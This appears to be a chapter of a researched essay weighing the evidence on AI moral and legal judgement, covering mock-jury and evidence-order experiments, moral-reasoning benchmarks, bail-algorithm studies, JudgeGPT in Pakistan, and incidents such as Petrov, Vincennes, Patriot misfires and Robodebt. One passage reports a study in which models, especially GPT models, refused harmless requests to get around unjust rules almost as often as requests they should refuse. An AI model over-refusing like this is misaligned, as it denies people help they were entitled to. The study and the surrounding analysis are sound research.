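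The models' average estimate of the probability of guilt was slightly higher than people's, at 64% against 59%, yet they convicted in 21% of cases against 49% for people. If both sets of estimates roughly follow bell curves, people convicted when their estimate was above about 60%, and the models when theirs was above about 74%. The models' threshold is closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt, though it still seems low.

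The models shared some of the human jurors' biases. The models' odds of reaching a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for a white defendant as for a Black one, and the jurors had also been harsher on white defendants. The models' odds of convicting were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. Several independent accusations can be real evidence, so it seems too strong to call this reasoning a logical fallacy, as Sun and colleagues do. Courts often restrict such evidence because jurors may give it too much weight.

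Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini do not faithfully replicate how jurors reason. This is a serious problem for a lawyer who wants to predict a jury, but a model that differs from jurors could be better or worse than they are.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a decision-maker has erred without knowing the right answer. The same evidence should lead to the same verdict in any order, so if the order changes the verdict, at least one verdict is wrong. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people on six simplified Polish criminal cases. The models and participants rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), and in some experimental trials they also gave a rating halfway through the evidence.

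| | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference | Difference with a halfway rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 did better than people, but the order of the evidence still affected it. Telling it to act as a legal expert or to reason carefully did not reliably reduce the effect, and telling it to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39 points. The models had to reply with only a number, so they might do better if they could write out their reasoning first.

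Newer models do not improve in every respect. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) finds that neither a model's size nor its release date significantly affected its judicial fairness, which is distinct from following the law.

When Posner and Saran repeated the war-crimes experiment with the same settings, 24 of GPT-4o's 100 individual decisions changed, although the overall pattern did not. GPT-5's 200 correct answers are more like one judge answering repeatedly than 200 judges agreeing. They show that the model is reliable on this dispute, but more runs of the same case would not show how it handles a different one.

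### What a case file leaves out

The experiments probably understate how well judges decide real cases, where they usually have more time, clerks to check their reasoning and colleagues to consult. A clerk or colleague might have noticed that Rodgers moved after the crash. The mock jurors' verdicts are also a poor guide to real juries, which hear live witnesses and deliberate together.

The files made the task easier for the models too. In the accident case, an earlier judge had established the facts and put a value on Parker's injuries, and two lawyers had set out the arguments on each side. GPT-5 did not have to decide whether a witness was lying, notice that an important document was missing or ask Parker a question. These tasks can matter as much as applying the law, and a model that does one well may do the others poorly.

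In some decisions, much of the difficulty is working out what the case file should contain. Anyone writing up the girl with the goats as a case would have to state whether she was carrying a radio, but the Rangers had only heard a chirp.

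## Tests of moral reasoning in language models

The capacity claim, that machines cannot judge well enough, is hard to test because researchers cannot mark a moral verdict against an answer key the way they can at least mark a legal ruling against the law. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, found 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models, with the number doubling about every 14 months. Three-quarters of them compared the models' verdicts with a reference, such as the opinions of a crowd or of experts.

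### Answers that people prefer

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Lazar recalls that the idea of an AI system being competent at moral reasoning was still fanciful in mid-2022. Chatbots then began to give sensible answers to moral questions, and researchers asked people to compare these with human answers without telling them who had written which. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found that people preferred a model's moral reasoning to that of other people. Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could rival an expert ethicist in readers' judgement.

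When readers prefer a language model's answer to a person's, this is weak evidence that the model has good judgement. People like long, fluent answers, which language models produce easily and people paid a small fee to write a paragraph about euthanasia usually do not. Readers may also fail to notice a consideration that both answers left out.

### One case told two ways

Kilov and colleagues divided moral judgement into five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. In 2025 they gave these tasks to six models and to people recruited online. In each of two experiments, almost 600 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task.

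The first experiment used twelve cases from earlier research, such as a doctor in a war who has enough medicine for only one of two patients. The second used twelve new cases, which buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided words like "steal" that flag a moral problem. An invented case shows the difference. This is the ready-made version:

> Omar, a care worker, discovers that his colleague Jo is stealing painkillers from a resident who is in agony. Jo is a single mother and would lose her job. Should Omar report her or keep quiet?

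And this is the same case with the facts buried:

> Omar works nights at a care home with green carpets. The lift was out again on Tuesday, so he carried Mrs Lund's supper up the stairs. She had not touched her lunch and was gripping the bed rail with both hands. Her chart showed two white tablets at noon. In the staff room, Jo was on the phone to her son about football boots. Her coat had slipped off its hook, and a strip of white tablets lay beside it. Outside it had started to rain. What should Omar do?

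The writer of the first version has already identified the theft, the suffering and the two options, leaving little to work out. In the second, Omar has to connect the bed rail with the tablets and ignore the carpets. He should also consider whether Jo has her own prescription.

Kilov and colleagues used the paired comparisons to estimate a strength, β, for each model, with the strength of human answers fixed at 0. A model's chance of beating a human answer is 1/(1 + e^−β). For example, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for picking out relevant features in the ready-made cases, so its answer would beat a human one about 58% of the time. The table gives these chances for the same task in both experiments, where the difference from people was statistically significant.

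| | Ready-made cases | Buried facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

On the ready-made cases, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, the models' main weakness was in identifying what mattered. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighing features, though Gemini was better at noticing missing information. No model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

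The reversal is modest, and its cause is uncertain. The new cases used neutral language, included irrelevant detail and could not have appeared in the models' training data, and any of these differences might explain the result. GPT-4o had helped to rewrite the new cases, which may have given it an advantage. Both experiments compared the models with the best of several human answers, so the results understate how well the models would do against a typical human answer.

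The raters' reliability is a bigger worry. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of them agreed on the winner of a comparison, but about 64% would agree if eight raters chose at random. The raters also saw no difference between answers from professional philosophers and answers from people recruited online. A career in philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or the raters may have been unable to recognise good moral reasoning, in which case the models' scores mean little as well.

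Those six models are now old. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones without human raters. They used language models to generate 1,000 cases, then added irrelevant details, an unrelated chat or a short emotional story. Each model listed the morally relevant features of the original and altered versions, and software measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The additions often changed the number of features listed, but the content stayed similar for all eight models. Lazar, who worked on both studies, concludes that models "see right through the noise".

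This conclusion is too strong, because a stable answer can be wrong. A model that listed "harm, honesty and fairness" for every case would pass perfectly. The study relies on earlier research to show that models do well on clean cases. It also selected cases with plenty of moral vocabulary and added clutter to them, so its cluttered cases are more like the first version of Omar's story with green carpets added than like the second version. Newer models may well be able to work out what is happening to Mrs Lund, but this experiment did not test that. Lazar accepts that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones, although it did reveal the weakness of one very small model.

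### Marking against philosophers' lists

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a marking scheme written by philosophers. Each scheme has roughly 10 to 30 criteria, weighted by importance. For Omar's case, a scheme might give 3 points for noticing that Mrs Lund may be in pain, 2 for considering an innocent explanation and 1 for considering Jo's son. One model writes an analysis, and a second model judges whether the analysis meets each criterion. An analysis that mentioned the pain and the son but assumed Jo was guilty would get 4 points out of 6, or 67%.

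Real scores are similar. Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar re-marked the analyses of thirteen models for *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, and the models scored between 63% and 75%. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) wrote in their introduction to the benchmark on the Scale Labs website that such systems "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them". The scores cannot establish that, because nobody has measured how people would score. A philosopher who wrote a short, sensible analysis of Omar's case might also miss a third of another philosopher's points.

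Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' own task, which was to write the marking scheme. They then checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' schemes for 100 dilemmas:

| | Philosophers' points captured in the model's scheme | Score for the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
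| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

When asked for a full list of considerations, the best models produce nearly everything a philosopher would. A model that scores 70% on a test may therefore still know the other 30%.

However, the measure rewards a model for including the right considerations and does not penalise it for pointless ones. A list of every possible consideration would capture 100%, but a good judge also has to leave things out. The last four models in the table are small and much weaker than the first three, yet they captured almost as much. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge, but it may be that listing considerations is easy and reveals little about judgement. The models' own analyses did separate the strong models from the weak ones, so the original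 test was probably measuring something real.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' criteria were too exacting. Some combined several demands, such as asking for a solution to be both suitable and humane, and 44% broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria, the average score rose from 71% to 89%. Some of the originals probably needed rewriting, but making criteria more general usually raises scores. Under the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0%, slightly more than the far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either nearly every model is now good at basic moral analysis, or the revised criteria are too easy to meet.

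Models graded the responses as well as rewriting the criteria. Kilov, Guyot, Lazar and colleagues compare using one model to judge another's moral sensitivity to "having the students mark each other's homework". This objection does little to undermine the 89.0% figure, because the grader was given a philosopher's point and only had to find the same point in the model's list, which is closer to reading comprehension than to moral judgement. The objection matters more for the rewriting, where GPT-5.4 in effect decided what the philosophers should have asked for, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its work. Philosophers could settle whether the new criteria are better by comparing the two versions without knowing which was which.

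Models also helped to count the points that only one side included. Across 100 dilemmas, points found only in the schemes of eleven models outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' schemes by 2.26 to 1. Many of the extra points were about writing a good answer, including 816 about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and 597 about framing the dilemma in a balanced way. But the models' schemes also included respect for people's dignity in 50 places where the philosophers' schemes did not, while the reverse was true in 4.

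Language models can now very probably identify the considerations that matter in a written dilemma, but a model could identify all of them and still give them the wrong weight.

### Verdicts that change for no good reason

Some psychologists report that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models by inserting a short, unrelated story before each moral question, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell.

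Some questions had one clearly right option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. On these questions, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the right option. In another test, they made Gemma 3 4B 48 percentage points more likely to call someone's behaviour wrong. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help and made some of them worse.

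Three of the four models that answered these text questions were small, and the effects were weaker for the fourth, GPT-4.1. Shaw and colleagues did not give people the same questions, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether models are more distractible than people. The results do show that a small, cheap model would be a poor choice for an important decision. This matters because armies and hospitals may want software that runs on their own modest hardware.

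Kilov, Guyot and colleagues included the same stories in their irrelevant material and found little effect on which features models listed. The two results are compatible. The newer models may be better, or a model may list the same features before and after a story about a foul smell but weigh them differently.

Other irrelevant changes also affect models' answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that the answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported that language models showed stronger cognitive biases in moral decisions than people did. This finding casts doubt on the comparative reply's claim that freedom from human bias is one of a machine's advantages.

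In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices are consistent with one another. They imagine a model choosing between three military targets. Attacking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would destroy an ally's tank, and attacking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Whichever target it picks, it has judged another to be less bad. Its choices are intransitive, so no ranking from best to worst could have produced them.

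The experiment used everyday wrongs rather than targets. It covered seven kinds, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which make 21 possible pairs. Five models judged which wrong in each pair was worse, at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders. That gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 in all. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model and applied three standards:

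| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several consistent rankings could produce the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The first result, 36 consistent rankings in 60 attempts, is far above chance. There are 2²¹ ways to answer 21 two-way questions, about 2.1 million, and only 7! = 5,040 of them fit a ranking of seven items. A model that answered at random would therefore succeed about once in 416 attempts. Some of this consistency may come from the examples rather than the models' values, because the physical harms were more severe than the acts of disloyalty at every level.

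The effect of order is more damaging. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two options in every pair, the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok 4.1 went from treating physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs to treating it as the second least bad. How much a wrong matters can't depend on which option comes first in the question, so these changes are harder to defend than intransitive choices. A particularist could defend some of those by arguing that how much a ruined temple matters may depend on the alternative.

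Wasson and colleagues found that averaging each model's 12 sets hid this variation. On average, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. For three of these four, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. This matters for high-stakes uses because a defendant or patient receives a single decision. Earlier studies that averaged models' answers and reported human-like values may have the same problem.

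GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models tested, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. The others were Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The method needs the probability of the first word, so all five had to answer without reasoning first. Models that can reason before answering might do better. Claude was not tested because Anthropic does not release first-word probabilities.

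Lazar's laboratory used a different method and found a related problem. It wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, with each statement clearly better than the last. If a model prefers saving ten people to some unrelated benefit, for example, it should prefer saving a hundred at least as often. The best models scored 70% to 80% for consistency, compared with 10% for a model not yet trained to be an assistant.

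None of the studies described here tested models released in the autumn of 2026. Larger and newer models have generally been more consistent, so the specific failures reported here may already be out of date. Anyone considering a new model for bail or triage decisions can repeat most of these tests cheaply, and should do so before relying on it.

### What a better test would need

In their *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues describe three problems that make moral competence hard to test, which UAB Reporter summarises.

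Because models learn from much of the internet, they may have seen the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, and may only be imitating good reasoning. Haas and colleagues recommend testing them on strange new cases that have no usual answer to repeat, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. The second Kilov experiment partly met this standard by using new cases, whereas MoReBench drew on existing collections that models may have seen.

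Moral considerations also interact. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not when you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test should therefore change both relevant and irrelevant details. The verdict on Jo should change if she had her own prescription, but not if the carpets were blue. Distractor studies change only irrelevant details, so a model could pass them by never changing its verdict. It would then treat Jo as a thief even if she had her own prescription.

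The third problem is pluralism. Reasonable people and whole cultures disagree about some moral questions, so a test that accepts only one answer per case will sometimes mark a good answer wrong. Haas and colleagues suggest that a global effort may be needed to write tests for different cultures. Lazar's laboratory instead assesses whether an answer is reasonable, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range. Snoswell and colleagues found that only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed assessed verdicts this way.

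This is fairer, but somebody still has to decide which answers are acceptable. In the second Kilov experiment, 73% of the raters lived in the United Kingdom. When a decision affects other people, a reasonable answer may not be enough. Two hospitals might reasonably rank patients for a ventilator in different ways, but if both adopt the same model, its ranking will apply to all their patients.

Another limitation is that only five of the 69 papers used anything other than text, while a weapon receives images from a camera. *EgoNormia*, a test that uses first-person video, found that the best models were far worse than people at recognising what social norms require. Lazar thinks many of its multiple-choice questions are ambiguous, so his laboratory has labelled 190 clips of its own, but it has no human scores to compare with the models'. Until there is a better comparison, good results on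 written dilemmas cannot support much confidence in a machine that has to judge a situation from images.

### From good verdicts to good conduct

Someone can know what they ought to do and not do it. Lazar separates analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. Nearly all the tests measure analytical competence. Of the 69 papers, only two put models in interactive scenarios where one choice affects what happens next. Snoswell and colleagues conclude from other research that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict how well it behaves.

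A study by Lazar and his colleagues tested whether language models would help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when doing so would hurt nobody. They mixed these requests with ones that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, and Grok helped with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though they also refused too often. Lazar blames the way companies train models to follow rules, not an inability to see that a rule is bad. If he is right, a model might reason well about unjust rules and still enforce them.

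People also sometimes do what they know is wrong. Some of the soldiers who hit or kicked civilians in Iraq surely knew that it was wrong. But we have long experience of how people fail, and we have courts, colleagues and reputations to restrain them. Lazar hopes that developers can give models something like a good character, which would guide them in situations that nobody foresaw. Since morality can't be fully codified, this would work better than any list of rules, because a character does not need a rule for every case.

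Such a character may not carry over well to unfamiliar situations. In the ladder experiment, models were less consistent about subjects further from their alignment training, which is meant to shape their values and conduct. Lazar suspects that this training strengthens one of the many characters a model could play, and that the model becomes incoherent again on unfamiliar subjects. He has not yet tested this explanation.

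This matters most for rare and dangerous decisions, because developers can provide few realistic examples of them. A hospital can usually assume that a nurse who was honest about painkillers in her last job will be honest about them in the next, but it would have to check this for a model.

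## Field records and incidents from automated systems in use

A model that does well on written dilemmas may still do harm, or no good, when a court or an army relies on it. The best records of such use come from bail decisions, because courts record whom judges release and whether those people return to court.

### An algorithm for New York's bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) examines about 750,000 bail decisions that New York City judges made between 2008 and 2013. The judges were supposed to focus on whether the defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the study's results mostly means missed court dates.

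The researchers trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court, using their age, current charge and criminal record, but not their race. The algorithm combines many small decision trees into one estimate of risk. Each tree sorts defendants by simple questions, such as whether they have missed court before. The training program builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

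In simulations, letting an algorithm choose whom to release cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

The study had to rely on simulation because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective-labels problem. Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with the same age and record, because the judge may have noticed something in court that the data omit, such as a gang tattoo.

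Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by using the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. These invented figures show how that helps.

| | Released, out of 100 | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge's 90, minus the 10 the algorithm rates riskiest | 80 | 12 |

The two judges see similar defendants. The algorithm would jail ten of the 90 people the lenient judge released. If six of those ten missed court, the algorithm matches the strict judge's release rate with three fewer missed court dates. Those ten people's outcomes are known because the lenient judge released them.

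This method provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, so the researchers tried several assumptions about how badly those defendants might have behaved if released. The 41.9% figure depends more on these assumptions than the 24.7% figure does, because it involves releasing many more people.

The study's findings about the judges are more secure. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk defendants accused of minor crimes and jailing low-risk defendants accused of serious ones. Strict judges picked the extra defendants they jailed from across the whole range of risk. If they had only been more cautious, they would have jailed the next-riskiest defendants.

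A model trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges themselves did. It had learned their habits, including the bad ones, so its main advantage was probably that it applied them consistently. Like the asylum records, this is evidence of noise.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, describes a later analysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made such mistakes improved on the judges alone. Whether replacing them in every decision was also an improvement depended on the policy's goal.

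### What judges do with a score

Few courts let an algorithm decide alone. The judge usually sees a score or a recommendation and may override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined how well these overrides worked in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used risk scores for years.

The study compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not count against a judge. On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

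The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which were not in the algorithm's data, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent offence while on release. The study included only 62 judges, so the better group contains about six people, and we should be cautious about generalising from them.

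This is good evidence for the comparative reply, at least about prediction. It also suggests that a court could do even better by letting its few skilled judges override the algorithm, if it could identify them.

Judges sometimes override a risk score for reasons other than predicting reoffending. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a score to help judges keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just above and just below the cut-off. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the score did influence judges. But judges followed fewer than half of its recommendations to avoid custody, and they seemed to use it less over time. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

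One reason is that judges were lenient with young offenders, who had some of the highest scores. Young offenders' chance of custody rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older offenders. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think that he is less to blame. If we grade judges only on reoffending, this leniency looks like a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier studies, including the New York one, overestimated how often judges predict badly. They may be right, but leniency toward young defendants does not seem to explain the poor overrides that Angelova and colleagues found, because their results were similar across ages.

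Discretion also allowed favouritism in Virginia, where judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

A recommendation can change decisions without telling the judge anything new. Albright (2024) found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 50% in marginal cases, probably because the recommendation would protect judges from some of the blame if the defendant later committed a violent crime. Stevenson and Doleac suggest the same explanation for a result in Virginia, where a score designed to lengthen sentences for high-risk sex offenders instead shortened sentences for sex offenders overall.

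### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Between 2017 and 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court. In a random half of its bail hearings, the presiding official saw a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature without payment. The recommendation came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple score based on age and criminal history.

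Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. They found no significant change in new criminal activity, which followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, or in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from 1,891 cases to ask whether the score made the decisions more accurate. An official can release someone who goes on to offend, which the records show, or demand cash from someone who would have behaved anyway, which they do not. The trial's design gets around this version of the selective-labels problem:

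needless cash bail = people who would behave if released − people released who did behave

Nobody knows what proportion of people would behave if released, but it should be about the same in both halves because the cases were divided at random, so it cancels out when we subtract one half from the other. Suppose that in every 100 cases where officials saw the score, they released 60 people who then behaved, and in every 100 where they did not see it, they released 58 such people. The score would have prevented two needless demands for cash per 100 cases, whatever the unknown proportion was.

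In the real data, officials' decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they had not seen it and about 76% when they had, but their error rate did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the PSA alone would have demanded cash needlessly more often than the officials did, and so would Llama 3, a language model they gave the same facts about each person. Llama 3 is now old, and a newer model might do better, although it would still have only a dozen facts about each person.

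The results from Wisconsin and New York are compatible. The PSA is much cruder than the New York algorithm, and Griffin and colleagues found that it was poor at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones. They also estimated that the type of bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, so even perfect predictions might have achieved little.

The PSA is more typical of what courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six such tools had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend or miss court had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so a coin toss would give 0.5. They conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on what courts do.

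### How much risk justifies jail

Even a perfectly calibrated risk score does not settle the moral question of whom to jail before trial. If 100 defendants each have a 25% chance of offending before trial, 25 would offend and the other 75 would not, and the court must still decide whether to jail them all.

Let p be the chance of an offence, C the harm an offence does and J the harm of jailing someone needlessly. Someone who cares only about minimising harm should jail the defendant when

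p × C > (1 − p) × J, or equivalently p > J / (C + J).

If an offence is three times as bad as a needless jailing, the cut-off is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off falls to 10%, and the court will jail nine harmless people at that level of risk for each offence it prevents. A court can use crime records to help estimate p, but not to decide how bad three months in a cell are compared with a burglary. Some people would reject the formula altogether because they think it is wrong to jail an unconvicted person for something they might do.

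These weights also affect which decision-maker looks better. In the Wisconsin data, officials clearly did better than the PSA alone if a needless demand for cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime the threshold was 0.35, so officials did better even if a violent crime is nearly three times as bad as needless cash bail. Below these thresholds, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not tell which was better. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, similarly suggested that the PSA's recommendations were too severe unless the county considered misconduct very harmful.

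### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and a backlog of more than two million cases. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group received the assistant and training in its use, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a control group took only the general course.

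Judges who received the specific training sent about 212 more prompts each than judges in the control group, while those who took the general course sent 25 more. In a district where about 20% of the judges had received the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case fell slightly.

The evidence on speed is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. Judges were assigned at random, but the official figures count cases by district, so the researchers had to compare districts with more and fewer trained judges, using only one year of data after the training.

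The evidence on quality is weaker still. People who are poor or tired of waiting may not appeal a wrong ruling, and it will take years to find out how often higher courts reverse the decisions. Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare each judge's rulings from before and after the trial began. It chose the later ruling in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and specific training, and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of these comparisons, and the model's choices matched theirs almost as often as the lawyers' choices matched each other. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the later rulings were more just, because an unjust ruling can be well written.

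Judges used JudgeGPT mostly to clarify the law and improve their drafts, and they remained responsible for the decisions, so the trial did not test whether the machine could replace them. The trial is good evidence that a machine can help overworked judges, which matters to people who have waited years for a hearing.

### A false alarm and an airliner

Military systems are rarely tested in randomised trials, so people arguing about them usually rely on incidents. The most famous happened in September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

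Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He did not control any missiles, but his report could have influenced the people who did.

Critics of automation can reasonably cite this incident, because the machine was wrong and Petrov corrected it by considering what an enemy would plausibly do, which the satellite system was not programmed to do. But engineers could have programmed some of his reasoning, for example by requiring ground radar to confirm a launch. Petrov also had to judge only whether the missiles existed, not whether it would be right to retaliate if they did.

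In July 1988, human error led the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but members of the crew came to believe that it was a fighter diving towards them, and the captain ordered them to fire.

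This incident supports the comparative reply, because the machine's data were accurate and frightened people misread them. But the system did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, and its main displays did not clearly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A clearer display might have saved the passengers without giving the machine control of the missiles. We also do not know what an automatic system would have done, since that would depend on its rules for firing.

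### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly planes. In March 2003 a battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to react, fired and killed both airmen. In April the system misclassified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

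In the second case, according to Scharre's book, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Both incidents support the critics' claim that machines misidentify targets. They also show that a person in the loop may add little. The Army had trained its crews to trust the system, and they had no quick way to check it. The Tornado's identification signal had not reached the battery, so a person relying on the same information might have made the same mistake. A defender of automation can also say that people could not stop ballistic missiles without fast machines.

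### Robodebt

The most harmful system in this section, an automated Australian government scheme later known as Robodebt, may also have been the simplest. From 2015, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight of the year.

Suppose someone was unemployed for half the year, truthfully reported no income, and then earned A$26,000 in a new job. The scheme would have spread those earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which they claimed benefits. It would have treated A$13,000 as hidden income, and they would have had to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

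The law based benefits on what people had actually earned each fortnight, so debts calculated this way were unlawful. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019. A royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel".

Robodebt's computers did the arithmetic correctly. Officials chose the rule, removed most of the checks that staff had previously made and continued despite warnings that the scheme was unlawful. The case is strong evidence that automating a human mistake makes it more damaging, because the system applied the rule consistently and so made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. It is poor evidence that machines judge badly, since the error was in the rule officials chose.

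### Signing off on a machine's suggestions

Many armies and courts promise that a person will approve a machine's recommendations. This approval can be worthless because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Schwarz and Renic cite a Bloomberg report that put Project Maven's speed at up to 80 targets an hour and described the work as "Accept, Accept, Accept". At the top speed, each target gets 45 seconds, and if 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the reviewer accepted them all, four wrong targets an hour would get through. But the report does not give the share of suggestions that reviewers rejected, and we do not know how much checking had already taken place.

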